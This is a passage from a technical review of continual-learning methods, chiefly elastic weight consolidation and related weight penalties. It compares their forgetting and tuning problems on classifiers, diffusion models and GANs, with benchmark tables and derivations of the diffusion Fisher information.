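| Replay of generated images | 99.5 | 95.7 | 90.8 | 92.5 | 95.1 | 92.2 |
| Replay with distillation | 99.6 | 96.8 | 91.8 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 96.4 |
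| Joint training | 99.7 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 97.7 | 97.6 | 97.6 |

When given the task label, all four methods come within about one percentage point of joint training on split MNIST. When the model must choose among all ten digits without the label, EWC, online EWC and SI score 20%, the same as plain fine-tuning, while replay stays above 90%.

The domain-incremental results depend on the dataset. On permuted MNIST the weight penalties reach 94% or 95%, probably because a new pixel shuffle mainly needs new weights near the input. On split MNIST they reach about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. There the same two output units must handle every pair of digits, and learning to separate an 8 from a 9 does not help the network keep a 0 apart from a 1.

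LwF does worse than plain fine-tuning on permuted MNIST in two of the three settings. The shuffled images of one task look nothing like those of another, so the old network's outputs on the new images hold little information about the old task. The loss weighting makes this worse, because this version of LwF gives the current task only $1/N$ of the weight on the $N$th task. By the tenth task, nine-tenths of the weight goes to preserving those outputs.

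van de Ven and colleagues extended the comparison to split CIFAR-100, with ten tasks of ten classes. They pretrained the convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 and froze them, so the methods had to protect only the fully connected layers on top.

| Method | Task | Domain | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 61.4 | 18.4 | 7.7 |
| Separate small networks | 76.8 | – | – |
| EWC | 76.3 | 21.7 | 8.2 |
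| SI | 74.8 | 22.6 | 8.1 |
| LwF | 78.6 | 29.5 | 25.6 |
| Replay of generated images | 71.4 | 20.5 | 9.7 |
| Replay of 100 stored images per class | 76.4 | 39.0 | 37.6 |
| Joint training | 78.8 | 46.9 | 49.8 |

The second row divides the available weights equally among the tasks and trains a small separate network for each, which rules out forgetting. In the task-incremental setting, EWC scores 15 points higher than plain fine-tuning but still doesn't beat the separate networks. LwF beats them by 1.8 points, so it must be sharing something useful between tasks. Van de Ven and colleagues think researchers should treat separate networks as the lower baseline whenever the task label is available.

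In the class-incremental column, EWC and SI again match plain fine-tuning. LwF does much better than it did on digits, perhaps because all the tasks contain similar photographs, but it reaches only half the accuracy of joint training. Replay of generated images also collapses. It succeeded on MNIST because digits are easy to imitate, a limit van de Ven and Tolias pointed out in 2019.

### Why protecting the old classes isn't enough

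The class-incremental failure doesn't require any forgetting in the usual sense. Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019), in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, give a tiny example in which the old weights never move. Each input is a pair of numbers, and the network scores each class by multiplying the input by that class's weights and adding up. The first task has the points $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, and the network learns the weights $(-1, 0)$ for class 0 and $(1, 0)$ for class 1. The second task has the points $(0, -2)$ and $(-3, -2)$, and the network learns $(1, 2)$ for class 2 and $(-1, 3)$ for class 3. These are all the scores:

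| Input (correct class) | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) (class 0) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| (1, 1) (class 1) | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| (0, −2) (class 2) | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| (−3, −2) (class 3) | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 |

Within each task, the correct class always has the higher score. Across all four classes, every point gets the wrong answer.

Ordinary training would correct the bottom two rows, because the new images are available and the loss compares all the output units on them. It can't correct the top two, because no old images remain on which the loss would penalize the overly high score for class 3.

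Training also pushes the output layer towards the new classes. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a wrong class's raw score is the probability the network gives that class. On an image from a new class, every old class is wrong, so each step lowers the old scores and raises the correct new one. In joint training, images from old classes counteract this by raising their own classes' scores and lowering the new ones.

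Van de Ven and colleagues kept output units for all ten digits active from the start when testing EWC, and found it made little difference. They did this because training on 0s and 1s then also teaches the unit for 2 to stay low on those images, and the exact posterior from Bayes' rule, which EWC approximates, would preserve what the unit learned. EWC's quadratic approximation loses most of it. Suppose the network gives an image of a 0 a probability of 0.999 of being a 0 and 0.001 of being a 2. The exact Fisher value for the raw score of class 2 on this image is about 0.001. If training on 2s raises that score by 10, the quadratic estimate of the added loss is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.001 \times 10^2 = 0.05$. The true loss rises by about 3.1, and the network now gives the image a 96% probability of being a 2.

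The hidden layers may also fail to learn the features that distinguish classes from different tasks. Lesort and colleagues imagine a first task of telling white cats from black cats and a second of telling white dogs from black dogs. A network can solve both using only colour, and a penalty that protects this solution perfectly does nothing to make the network learn what separates a cat from a dog.

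Their experiment used three datasets of ten classes each (digits, clothing and Japanese characters). EWC clearly beat plain fine-tuning when the network had a separate output layer for each task, but was hardly better when one output layer covered all 30 classes. They tuned the penalty strength in the first setting and reused it in the second, which was unfair to EWC. But EWC still scored 20% on split MNIST when van de Ven and Tolias searched a wide range of strengths.

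Replay works because it puts old and new images in the same batch. In class-incremental tests on MNIST, van de Ven and Tolias found that replay with even one stored image per class beat all the regularization-based methods. A generative classifier avoids comparing classes during training. It trains a separate generative model for each class and assigns an image to the class whose model fits it best. On split CIFAR-100, this approach scored 46.8% in the class-incremental setting, close to the 49.8% for joint training.

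### Choosing the penalty strength

The results of EWC and SI depend on the penalty strength. *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Generalization Performance in Continual Ridge Regression* (2025), a mathematical analysis of linear models with a squared penalty, explains that this strength is hard to choose because the best value minimizes the error over all tasks, including those that haven't arrived yet.

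Most researchers choose the regularization strength by training on the whole task sequence once for each candidate value, scoring each run on held-out data from every task, and keeping the best. This violates the continual learning setting, which allows only one pass through the tasks in order. Anyone who could do this in practice could also keep the old data and train on it.

van de Ven and Tolias made this objection and then ran such a search themselves, on the test sets, to give the competitors of replay the best possible chance. They chose strengths for EWC that were several orders of magnitude larger than usual. The two-digit tasks are so easy that the gradients almost vanish by the end of training, which leaves tiny Fisher values for the strength to multiply. This explains why some earlier papers had reported that EWC failed on split MNIST even with the task label. It also means that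 the MNIST table above shows EWC in a favourable light, so its failure in the class-incremental column is hard to blame on tuning.

The way hyperparameters are chosen can change the ranking of methods. In *A continual learning survey* (2019), the regularization-based methods forgot less with low learning rates, similar to those an earlier study had picked using validation data from every task. PackNet, which reserves a fixed set of weights for each task, became less accurate with the same rates. The survey calls results overoptimistic when hyperparameters are chosen using validation data from every task.

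Loke, Quadri and colleagues' 2025 replication of the original EWC paper shows another way old data can influence training. Like the original, it stopped training on a task when the error on all the tasks so far began to rise, and it measured that error on the old tasks' test sets. Training on most tasks stopped after only two passes through the data because the network had begun to forget, not because it had begun to overfit, so the stopping rule itself protected the old tasks. The replication confirmed that EWC forgets less than plain fine-tuning, but its accuracy fell short of the original's. Cross-validation had favoured a penalty strength of 1,000, while the final runs used 10,000 or 20,000.

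*Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (Lee, Hellan and colleagues, 2024) compared the usual search with four more realistic rules, including tuning on the first task alone and retuning on each new task. No rule was consistently better than the others, so the paper recommends the realistic ones. But it tested only replay methods, and the two rules that need no old data don't suit a weight penalty. During the first task there are no old weights to protect, so the penalty strength has no effect and can't be tuned. Tuning on the current task alone will usually favour a strength of zero, since a penalty normally makes the new task harder to learn.

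A more workable rule fixes the level of plasticity in advance. The survey's procedure starts with the settings that should disturb the old tasks least, then relaxes them until accuracy on the new task reaches a target. *Relative Parameter Importance in Task-Agnostic Replay-Free Continual Learning* (Suresh, Nkisi-Orji and Wiratunga, 2026) sets the target at 90% or 95% of what plain fine-tuning achieves on the new task. This rule uses only data the continual-learning setting allows, but the researcher has to accept whatever forgetting comes with the target, because there is no old data to measure it.

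### Results on pretrained networks

Many recent studies start from a large pretrained network, which already has useful features. Suresh and colleagues used the language model BERT and trained only small added modules and the output layer. Their method, a version of MAS, first trains a temporary copy on the new task with no penalty to find which weights matter for that task. It then sets each weight's penalty using the ratio $a/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the weight's importance for the old tasks and $b$ its importance for the new one, so weights that matter mainly to the new task can move more freely.

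In the class-incremental test, the model learned to recognize 25 types of request to a home assistant, such as setting an alarm, five at a time. The scores are F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms. The new method scored 34.2, ahead of a variant of LwF at 21.6, but its average score on the earlier groups still dropped by 67 points. All the methods scored far below joint training.

The domain-incremental test, in which the model classified what clients said in counselling sessions and each task covered a new topic, was easier. Joint training scored 54.7 and plain fine-tuning 45.3. The new method reached 50.5 and the LwF variant 50.0, a difference too small to matter because scores varied by almost five points between task orders. Another MAS variant scored 43.9, below plain fine-tuning.

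Researchers still working on EWC have responded to its class-incremental failure in different ways. *Fishers for Free* (2025) tests EWC only in the task-incremental setting because it performs poorly in the other two settings. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* addresses the class-incremental setting without stored images. In some of its tests, the network learns to distinguish the first 50 of 100 classes through ordinary joint training, then learns the rest in groups of five or ten. *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning* (2026) applies EWC to low-rank adapters and reports the best overall accuracy among the methods it compares on CIFAR-100.

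Another response is to pair EWC with replay, as Harit, Prew and colleagues (2025) did in *EWC-Guided Diffusion Replay for Exemplar Free Continual Learning in Medical Imaging*. Hospitals often can't keep patients' scans for retraining, so after each task the team trained a diffusion model on that task's images and used it to generate 256 artificial ones. The classifier, a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on equal numbers of real images from the new task and generated images from earlier tasks, with an EWC penalty on its weights. The team used validation data to choose a penalty strength of 10, 50 or 100.

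One dataset was CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays with 14 labels that arrived in groups. AUROC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. DER++ replays stored real images.

| Method | Accuracy | Forgetting | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 64.8% | 26.9 | 0.802 |
| EWC | 70.5% | 19.4 | 0.824 |
| DER++ | 73.2% | 13.8 | 0.838 |
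| EWC with diffusion replay | 76.4% | 10.9 | 0.851 |
| Joint training | 79.1% | 0.0 | 0.869 |

EWC alone closes about a third of the AUROC gap between plain fine-tuning and joint training, and EWC combined with replay closes nearly three-quarters. When Harit and colleagues removed each part in turn, accuracy on CheXpert fell from 68.5% to 64.8% with replay alone and to 62.3% with EWC alone. Replay therefore contributes more, but EWC still adds 3.7 points.

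Harit and colleagues report a score of 76.4% for the full method in the main comparison but 68.5% in the test that removes parts of it, and they don't explain the difference. They also say that the method cuts forgetting on CheXpert by more than 30% relative to DER++, but the figures they report, 13.8 for DER++ and 10.9 for their method, amount to a 21% reduction. The methods rank in the same order in all three groups of datasets, so the main conclusion probably holds.

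The EWC penalty in this system protects the classifier, not the diffusion model. The diffusion model hardly needs protection, because the system stores its images as soon as a task ends and it never has to generate them again.

### What carries over to generators

Some of these problems will affect weight penalties in any kind of network. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging* (Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to reconstruct brain scans, first from healthy people and then from patients with a series of conditions, ending with brain tumours. Quality was measured by peak signal-to-noise ratio, in which a loss of 10 decibels means a squared error ten times as large. With one type of scan as input, plain sequential training lost up to 5.9 decibels on earlier groups, and EWC lost 10.2. With two types, the losses were 3.0 and 12.1. The two methods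 were close on a second measure, structural similarity, where EWC scored 0.835 against 0.829 for plain training with one type of scan, and 0.782 against 0.802 with two. This is a reconstruction task, not image generation from noise, but it shows that EWC can do worse than plain training outside classification.

The class-incremental failure shouldn't affect a generator that receives a label or a prompt. The generator never has to decide whether an image shows a 1 or a 2, so it doesn't need the missing comparison. Its situation is closer to the task-incremental setting, where EWC did well. If a well-tuned EWC penalty fails on a label-conditioned diffusion model, the cause is probably specific to diffusion models. But if the penalty strength was copied from another paper, or the new images look nothing like the old ones, the same failure could have happened in a classifier.

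## Tests on image generators: forgetting at one strength, no learning at another

Guo and colleagues argue in their survey that continual-learning methods built for classifiers do not carry over directly to generative models. Researchers have tested weight penalties directly on image generators in two kinds of experiment. In the first, they teach a large pretrained model one person or object after another, from a handful of photographs each. In the second, they train a smaller generator from scratch on one group of classes after another. The penalties have done much worse in the second kind.

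### Ten faces in a row

Smith and colleagues also tested EWC when they taught Stable Diffusion ten celebrity faces. They added the penalty to Custom Diffusion, which teaches the model a new subject by training a new word for it and the cross-attention matrices that process the prompt. Those matrices hold 2.23% of the weights in the U-Net, the network that predicts the noise, so EWC had only those weights to protect. The model trained for 2,000 steps on each face, with at least 15 photographs of each celebrity.

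The penalty strength was chosen by testing values across many orders of magnitude on a separate sequence of five concepts. The best value was 1,000,000. Stronger penalties kept the model from learning new faces, and weaker ones brought the forgetting back.

They then repeated the test on ten North American waterfalls, with 500 steps each. The table gives the final MMD and the forgetting score, which measures the change in the model's images of old concepts. All values are multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

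| Method | Faces, final MMD | Faces, change in old images | Landmarks, final MMD | Landmarks, change in old images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custom Diffusion, plain fine-tuning | 7.72 | 7.08 | 5.04 | 4.19 |
| Custom Diffusion with EWC | 4.64 | 2.95 | 4.61 | 3.25 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 5.57 | 3.96 | 4.44 | 3.37 |
| Textual Inversion (frozen model) | 2.98 | 0.00 | 3.84 | 0.00 |
| C-LoRA (their own method) | 2.04 | 0.32 | 2.82 | 0.30 |

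EWC helped on faces, cutting the final MMD by 40% and more than halving the change in old images, but Textual Inversion still did much better. On landmarks, EWC's advantage over plain fine-tuning was 0.43, less than the standard deviation of 0.74 across the plain runs, and LoRA with no penalty scored slightly better than EWC.

In the same paper, Custom Diffusion had an average MMD of 2.12 over a mix of faces and landmarks right after learning the first concept in a sequence, when there was nothing yet to forget. After ten faces, C-LoRA's MMD was still about that level, while EWC's was more than twice as high. C-LoRA also uses a weight penalty, though a different kind that a later section covers, so this experiment is evidence against EWC but not against weight penalties in general.

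Smith and colleagues describe the trade-off in a single sentence and print no results for the strengths they rejected, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the scores. They did plot a range of strengths for C-LoRA, whose performance also dropped at both ends but was usable in between. On a sequence of 50 concepts, C-LoRA eventually did worse than Textual Inversion. EWC did worse than C-LoRA there too.

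### How CLoG works

The broadest test is *CLoG*, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. It splits eight image collections into sequences of tasks:

| Dataset | Image size | Tasks | Content of each task | Training images per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 32 × 32 | 5 | 2 digits | 12,000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 32 × 32 | 5 | 2 kinds of clothing | 12,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 5 | 2 kinds of object | 10,000 |
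| ImageNet-1k | 64 × 64 | 20 | 50 classes | about 64,000 |
| Oxford-Flowers | 128 × 128 | 5 | 20 kinds of flower | about 1,400 |
| CUB-Birds | 128 × 128 | 10 | 20 species | about 1,200 |
| Stanford-Cars | 128 × 128 | 14 | 14 models of car | about 600 |
| Custom-Objects | 512 × 512 | 5 | 1 object | 5 |

On the first seven datasets, the generator starts from random weights and is conditioned on a class label. On Custom-Objects, it starts from Stable Diffusion and uses text prompts. Zhang and colleagues ran every method on the same five class orders and averaged the results.

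They compared EWC, SI, MAS and an equal penalty on all weights (L2) with plain fine-tuning, joint training, separate models and several replay methods. For every method with a penalty strength, they tried eight values, one for each power of ten from 0.001 to 10,000. They kept everything unrelated to continual learning the same, such as the network and the number of sampling steps, so that differences in image quality would come from the methods.

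In their one-line account of EWC, the importances depend on the overlap between two tasks' Fisher matrices, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues used that overlap only to study the network after training. The description may just be loose, but it leaves some doubt about exactly which penalty they ran.

### Results on diffusion models

This table gives the final FID with a diffusion model, averaged over all tasks. Lower is better.

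| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1k | Flowers | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 6 | 9 | 30 | 47 | 49 | 49 | 28 |
| Separate models | 4 | 10 | 37 | 57 | 70 | 133 | 202 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 115 | 140 | 116 | 91 | 103 | 99 | 43 |
| L2 | 184 | 190 | 175 | 119 | 192 | 183 | 254 |
| EWC | 158 | 140 | 127 | 100 | 99 | 101 | 49 |
| SI | 183 | 157 | 142 | 100 | 98 | 113 | 57 |
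| MAS | 137 | 162 | 124 | 130 | 213 | 198 | 282 |

No weight penalty clearly beat plain fine-tuning on any of the seven datasets. EWC was ahead only on flowers, by 4 points, with standard deviations across class orders of 8 for EWC and 16 for plain fine-tuning. It was clearly worse only on MNIST. On most of the others, there was no detectable difference over five runs. This is still a poor result because EWC triples the memory needed during training.

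On the cars, plain fine-tuning caused almost no forgetting, because training on one batch of car models helps the network considerably with the next, and 600 images are too few to learn from alone (separate models scored 202). With so little forgetting to prevent, a penalty could do little except hinder learning.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether some of their experimental choices had caused the result. On CIFAR-10, EWC still did worse than plain fine-tuning when they split the classes into two tasks (96 against 84) or ten (175 against 153), and when they raised the number of sampling steps from 50 to 200.

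### Separating learning from forgetting

The identity from the opening section separates how well the model learned each task from how much it later lost. With $T$ tasks, and forgetting measured as the later rise in FID on old tasks, it becomes

$$\text{average FID when learned} = \text{final FID} - \frac{T-1}{T} \times \text{forgetting}$$

For plain fine-tuning on MNIST this gives $115.5 - 0.8 \times 139.7 = 3.7$, close to the 4.1 that separate models reached, as it should be. Here is the same calculation for the other methods:

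| Method | MNIST, when learned | MNIST, later rise | CIFAR-10, when learned | CIFAR-10, later rise | ImageNet-1k, when learned | ImageNet-1k, later rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 3.7 | 139.7 | 30.0 | 107.0 | 31.7 | 62.9 |
| L2 | 22.4 | 202.1 | 68.6 | 132.7 | 98.8 | 21.5 |
| EWC | 4.5 | 192.2 | 31.3 | 119.7 | 34.2 | 69.2 |
| SI | 12.9 | 212.4 | 44.1 | 122.8 | 40.7 | 62.6 |
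| MAS | 137.4 | −0.2 | 123.5 | 1.0 | 130.0 | 0.3 |

EWC learned each new task about as well as plain fine-tuning did and then forgot it at least as badly. MAS forgot almost nothing because it learned almost nothing after the first task. The first task has no penalty, so on MNIST the model presumably learned it to an FID of around 4, which would put the average for the other four tasks at about 171. SI slowed learning a little and still forgot. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, L2 both learned new tasks poorly and forgot earlier ones.

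The benchmark shows both forgetting and failure to learn, but in different methods. Zhang and colleagues report only the strength they selected for each method, so the results do not show a single penalty moving from one failure to the other as its strength rises.

### The same penalties on a GAN

Zhang and colleagues also ran the benchmark on StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network. In this kind of model, one network is trained to generate images that a second network classifies as real, while the second is trained to tell generated images from real ones. The researchers left out ImageNet because training on it was too difficult.

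| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Flowers | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 41.2 | 66.5 | 63.0 | 99.5 | 48.4 | 33.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 61.0 | 94.1 | 103.3 | 132.0 | 112.6 | 68.2 |
| EWC | 54.7 | 87.2 | 95.3 | 131.6 | 156.1 | 100.2 |
| SI | 93.1 | 102.3 | 100.1 | 170.5 | 204.4 | 211.7 |
| MAS | 57.9 | 86.9 | 85.2 | 144.3 | 186.3 | 149.1 |

EWC and MAS both beat plain fine-tuning on the three datasets of small images, but most of these gains were within the variation between class orders. The exception was MAS on CIFAR-10, which improved FID by 18 points, with standard deviations of 3 for MAS and 11 for plain fine-tuning. On birds and cars, both penalties did considerably worse than plain fine-tuning.

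A weight penalty can therefore help a generator trained from scratch, at least sometimes. SI and MAS also swapped behavior between the GAN and the diffusion model. On MNIST, the GAN with SI learned poorly but forgot little, with an FID of 89 when it learned each task and a later rise of only 5, while the GAN with MAS learned fairly well (16) and then forgot (53). On the diffusion model, MAS prevented learning and SI allowed forgetting. This suggests that a penalty's real force depends on the size of the importances it produces in a given network, not only on the method, and that the search over strengths did not make up for the difference.

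### Customizing a pretrained model

EWC does better when the model can already generate images at the start. On Custom-Objects, Zhang and colleagues taught Stable Diffusion a dog, a toy duck, a cat, a backpack and a plush bear from five photographs each. They used both DreamBooth, which fine-tunes the U-Net and the text encoder, and Custom Diffusion. The score averages the generated images' CLIP similarity to the real object and to the prompt, and higher is better.

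| Method | DreamBooth | Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 78.5 | 79.6 |
| EWC | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| SI | 78.5 | 79.6 |
| MAS | 78.0 | 78.8 |
| Joint training | 80.1 | 80.3 |

With both DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion, EWC recovered well over half of the gap between plain fine-tuning and joint training. But the gap was only 1.5 points for DreamBooth and 0.7 for Custom Diffusion, and the standard deviations for EWC and plain fine-tuning with DreamBooth were about half a point each. Five quite different objects interfere with each other much less than ten human faces do, which is probably why Smith and colleagues found so much more forgetting.

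CLIP scores also miss details. Zhang and colleagues prefer features from DINO, a vision network trained without labels that is better at distinguishing one dog from another. By that measure, Custom Diffusion lost an average of 2.6 points on old objects with plain fine-tuning, 0.5 with EWC and none with MAS, but MAS had a lower final score than plain fine-tuning (64.9 against 67.4). Forgetting with EWC is more visible in the images than in either score. By the fifth object, the plush bear and its blue hat had almost entirely lost their colour.

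Two later papers added EWC and LwF as baselines. In *ConceptGuard*, Guo and Jin (2025) taught Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion, six concepts in sequence from a pool of people, pets and cartoon characters. Image alignment measures how closely a generated subject, shown alone or in a scene with other learned subjects, resembles the real one (higher is better). Forgetting is the drop in image alignment from its earlier best.

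| Method | Image alignment, one subject | Image alignment, several subjects | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 71.1 | 45.3 | 0.0 |
| DreamBooth | 73.2 | 49.8 | 6.8 |
| DreamBooth with EWC | 75.3 | 54.4 | 6.1 |
| DreamBooth with LwF | 77.7 | 56.7 | 5.2 |
| Custom Diffusion | 72.4 | 50.1 | 6.4 |
| Custom Diffusion with EWC | 74.9 | 55.1 | 5.5 |
| Custom Diffusion with LwF | 75.8 | 56.8 | 4.6 |
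| C-LoRA | 77.5 | 57.1 | 4.1 |
| ConceptGuard | 81.3 | 69.8 | 1.9 |

EWC reduced forgetting by only 10% to 14%, while LwF reduced it by about a quarter. LwF's success here is not a reliable guide to distillation in diffusion models, for reasons explained two sections below. Guo and Jin do not report the penalty strengths for either baseline, so readers can't tell whether they tuned them. Comparing sample images, they found that the methods with continual-learning strategies captured the details of each subject poorly.

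Guo and Jin's own method has the same trade-off. It replays generated images of old subjects and penalizes the distance between the LoRA weights for successive subjects. When they weighted either part more heavily, forgetting fell but so did the alignment scores, which they attributed to the model underfitting the newest subject. The change was gradual, though, and the method performed well across the values they tried.

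*Forget Less by Learning Together through Concept Consolidation* (Kaushik, Devulapally and colleagues, 2026) compared its method with the baselines over ten concepts, with three to five images each. Average image alignment was 73.7 for plain fine-tuning, 75.9 for EWC, 74.1 for LwF and 76.9 for C-LoRA. The paper's method, which first trains on each concept independently and then consolidates them, reached 79.8.

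EWC's gain over plain fine-tuning is modest but consistent. It scored higher on all ten concepts, while LwF did so on only five. On the tenth concept, EWC was ahead by a point. If the model learned the concepts in that order, it had no time to forget the tenth, so the penalty can't have been blocking new learning at the strength used.

In all four customization tests, EWC did somewhat better than no protection but was never the best method. This is a milder failure than on generators trained from scratch, where EWC was useless or worse.

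### Whether the search covered the right strengths

*CLoG* may not have tested EWC at high enough strengths. The highest it tried was 10,000, while the best value in the face experiment was 1,000,000. Smith and colleagues say they needed such a large number because the importances were far below 1 and the penalty had almost no effect without it.

The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the right $\lambda$ depends on how the loss and the Fisher values are computed. Most diffusion code averages the squared error over the $N$ numbers in an image instead of summing it. Averaging shrinks the loss by a factor of $N$, but it shrinks the Fisher values, which are squared gradients, by $N^2$. To keep the same balance between old and new tasks, $\lambda$ has to grow by a factor of $N$. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, so a theoretical $\lambda$ of 1 becomes about 3,000.

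The batched shortcut for the Fisher values weakens the penalty further, by a factor of roughly the batch size. With batches of 128, the two effects together mean that $\lambda$ would have to be around 390,000 to match $\lambda = 1$ without them. This is only a rough calculation, and Zhang and colleagues may have computed their Fisher values differently. But it shows that even a range covering seven orders of magnitude could stop short of the useful values.

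The diffusion model trained with EWC learned new tasks as readily as it did with plain fine-tuning, as expected if the penalty had almost no effect.

For MAS, the range seems to have been wrong in the opposite direction. On cars, MAS had an FID of 282, against 43 for plain fine-tuning. A weak enough penalty is effectively plain fine-tuning, so a sensible search that included one would have found a score near 43. Even a strength of 0.001 was therefore probably too strong. The MAS formula makes this plausible because it measures changes in the squared length of the whole output. For a network that predicts 3,072 noise values, that squared length is in the thousands, while the averaged loss to which the penalty is added is well below 1. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* found that MAS also protects weights that don't matter in classifiers.

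Zhang and colleagues also don't make it fully clear how they picked the winning penalty strength. They write that they chose it by the quality metrics, just after explaining that they computed those metrics on the current task to decide which checkpoint to save. If they also compared strengths on the current task, the search would always have favoured the weakest penalty, since protecting old tasks doesn't improve results on the newest one. That would explain EWC's heavy forgetting, but not why EWC finished 43 points behind plain fine-tuning on MNIST. Nothing else in the benchmark explains that gap either.

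These doubts weaken *CLoG* as evidence that no strength works, but they don't apply to the face experiment, which still counts against EWC. Smith and colleagues tested strengths far enough above and below their best value to find problems in both directions, and even at that value EWC did worse than a frozen model. The face experiment has other weaknesses: it used a single pretrained model, penalized 2.23% of the weights, and was run only three times.

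Improving the penalty itself might also help more than tuning its strength. In *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) blame the diagonal approximation, which the next section covers.

*CLOFAI* (2025) reports the same dilemma in a classifier that learns to tell real images from fake ones, with the fakes in each task coming from a different type of generator. At a moderate strength, EWC forgot about as much as plain fine-tuning, and once the strength was high enough to have an effect, the classifier began failing to learn new tasks. This is a domain-incremental test, and weight penalties had already struggled in that setting on split MNIST. The failures in image generators may therefore come partly from a general weakness of EWC when tasks pull the same weights in different directions.

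### Small networks and old architectures

The networks that *CLoG* trained from scratch were small by current standards. The diffusion model had 37 million parameters for the smallest images, 86 million for flowers, birds and cars, and 346 million for ImageNet. DreamBooth, by comparison, trained 937 million parameters of Stable Diffusion. EWC relies on the new task having a good solution close to the old weights, which is more likely in a network with plenty of spare capacity.

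Network size can't be singled out as the reason EWC did better on the pretrained models, because the two groups of tests differ in too many other ways. The pretrained models had already seen a vast range of images. They also learned from a few photographs over hundreds or a couple of thousand steps, rather than from thousands of images over 200 passes through the data. None of these studies varied the size of the network while keeping everything else the same. The one comparison within the benchmark gives little support to the size explanation, since EWC also failed to beat plain fine-tuning on ImageNet, where the network was nine times larger than on MNIST.

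All the diffusion models in these tests were U-Nets. Many newer image generators use a transformer to predict the noise, and these experiments don't show whether EWC would work any better on those.

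## Why no single penalty strength works

EWC has done poorly on image generators, perhaps because researchers missed the right penalty strength or perhaps because none exists. Tuning can't fix a penalty with the wrong shape, because any strength that protects the old tasks also blocks harmless changes. Tuning also doesn't help if the weights that suit the new task are far from the old ones, since the penalty keeps the network near its old weights. Both problems seem to affect diffusion models, although the evidence has gaps and comes mostly from one research group.

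### The Fisher information of a diffusion model

For a classifier, the Fisher information measures how fast the predicted label probabilities change as the weights move. A diffusion model assigns a probability $p_\theta(x)$ to every image instead of predicting labels. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, point out that this probability is hard to compute and that its gradient is even harder. When applied to diffusion models, EWC therefore uses the denoising loss in place of the likelihood.

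This works because squared error is the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian. If the network's output is the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, the negative log-probability of the true noise $\epsilon$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2$ plus a constant. At each timestep the network is then an ordinary regression model, and its Fisher matrix is

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x_0, t, \epsilon}\left[ J^\top J \right] \qquad\qquad J = \frac{\partial\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\partial \theta}$$

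$J$ has one row for each number in the output and one column for each weight. The importance of weight $i$ is the corresponding diagonal entry:

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_{x_0, t, \epsilon}\left[ \sum_j \left( \frac{\partial\, \epsilon_{\theta, j}}{\partial \theta_i} \right)^2 \right]$$

This sums the squared responses of all the output values to a small change in the weight, then averages over the old images, timesteps and noise.

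Mlodozeniec and colleagues call this a kind of Fisher matrix, but not the Fisher matrix of $p_\theta(x)$. It measures how much the network's noise predictions change, which is only indirectly related to how much the finished images change. The average over timesteps adds to the gap. A weight that matters only in the last 5% of the denoising steps gets a twentieth of the importance it has there. That is correct for the loss, which is also an average over timesteps, but those steps may matter more than that to how an image looks. (Some papers use "diffusion Fisher" for something else. In Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Access Diffusion Fisher*, it is the negative second derivative of the log density, and it has nothing to do with the importance of weights.)

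Zenke and colleagues warned in 2017 that computing the exact Fisher diagonal takes time proportional to the number of outputs, which limits EWC to networks with small outputs. A classifier for the ten digits needs ten backward passes per image. A diffusion model for 32 by 32 colour images has 3,072 outputs, so 500 images at one timestep each would take about 1.5 million passes.

Sampling avoids this computation, much as drawing a single label does for a classifier. The target becomes $\epsilon_\theta + z$, a sample from the network's own Gaussian, instead of the true noise. The gradient of the loss is then $-J^\top z$. Because the entries of the random noise $z$ are independent and have variance 1, the average of $J^\top z z^\top J$ is exactly $J^\top J$. Each sample takes one backward pass, however large the output is.

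An example with one weight and two outputs shows why the average is correct. Suppose the outputs' derivatives with respect to the weight are 3 and 4, so the exact importance is $9 + 16 = 25$. For simplicity, let each entry of $z$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The squared gradient $(3z_1 + 4z_2)^2$ is then either 49 or 1, and its average is 25. A single sample can be far off, but averaging over many images reduces the error. The compute needed for the Fisher values is therefore not what limits EWC on generators.

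Many implementations use the true noise as the target, which gives the empirical Fisher. The gradient is then $-J^\top(\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta)$, so it depends on the network's remaining error. At late timesteps the input is almost pure noise, and the network predicts that noise almost perfectly. At early timesteps the noise is faint and hard to pick out, so the error is larger. If the mean squared error is 0.5 at an early timestep and 0.005 at a late one, the early one gets 100 times as much weight in the empirical Fisher for the same sensitivity. Well-fitted examples therefore get little weight, as in classifiers. Wiest's correction for this dependence on error recovers $J^\top J$ exactly in a squared-error model with one output.

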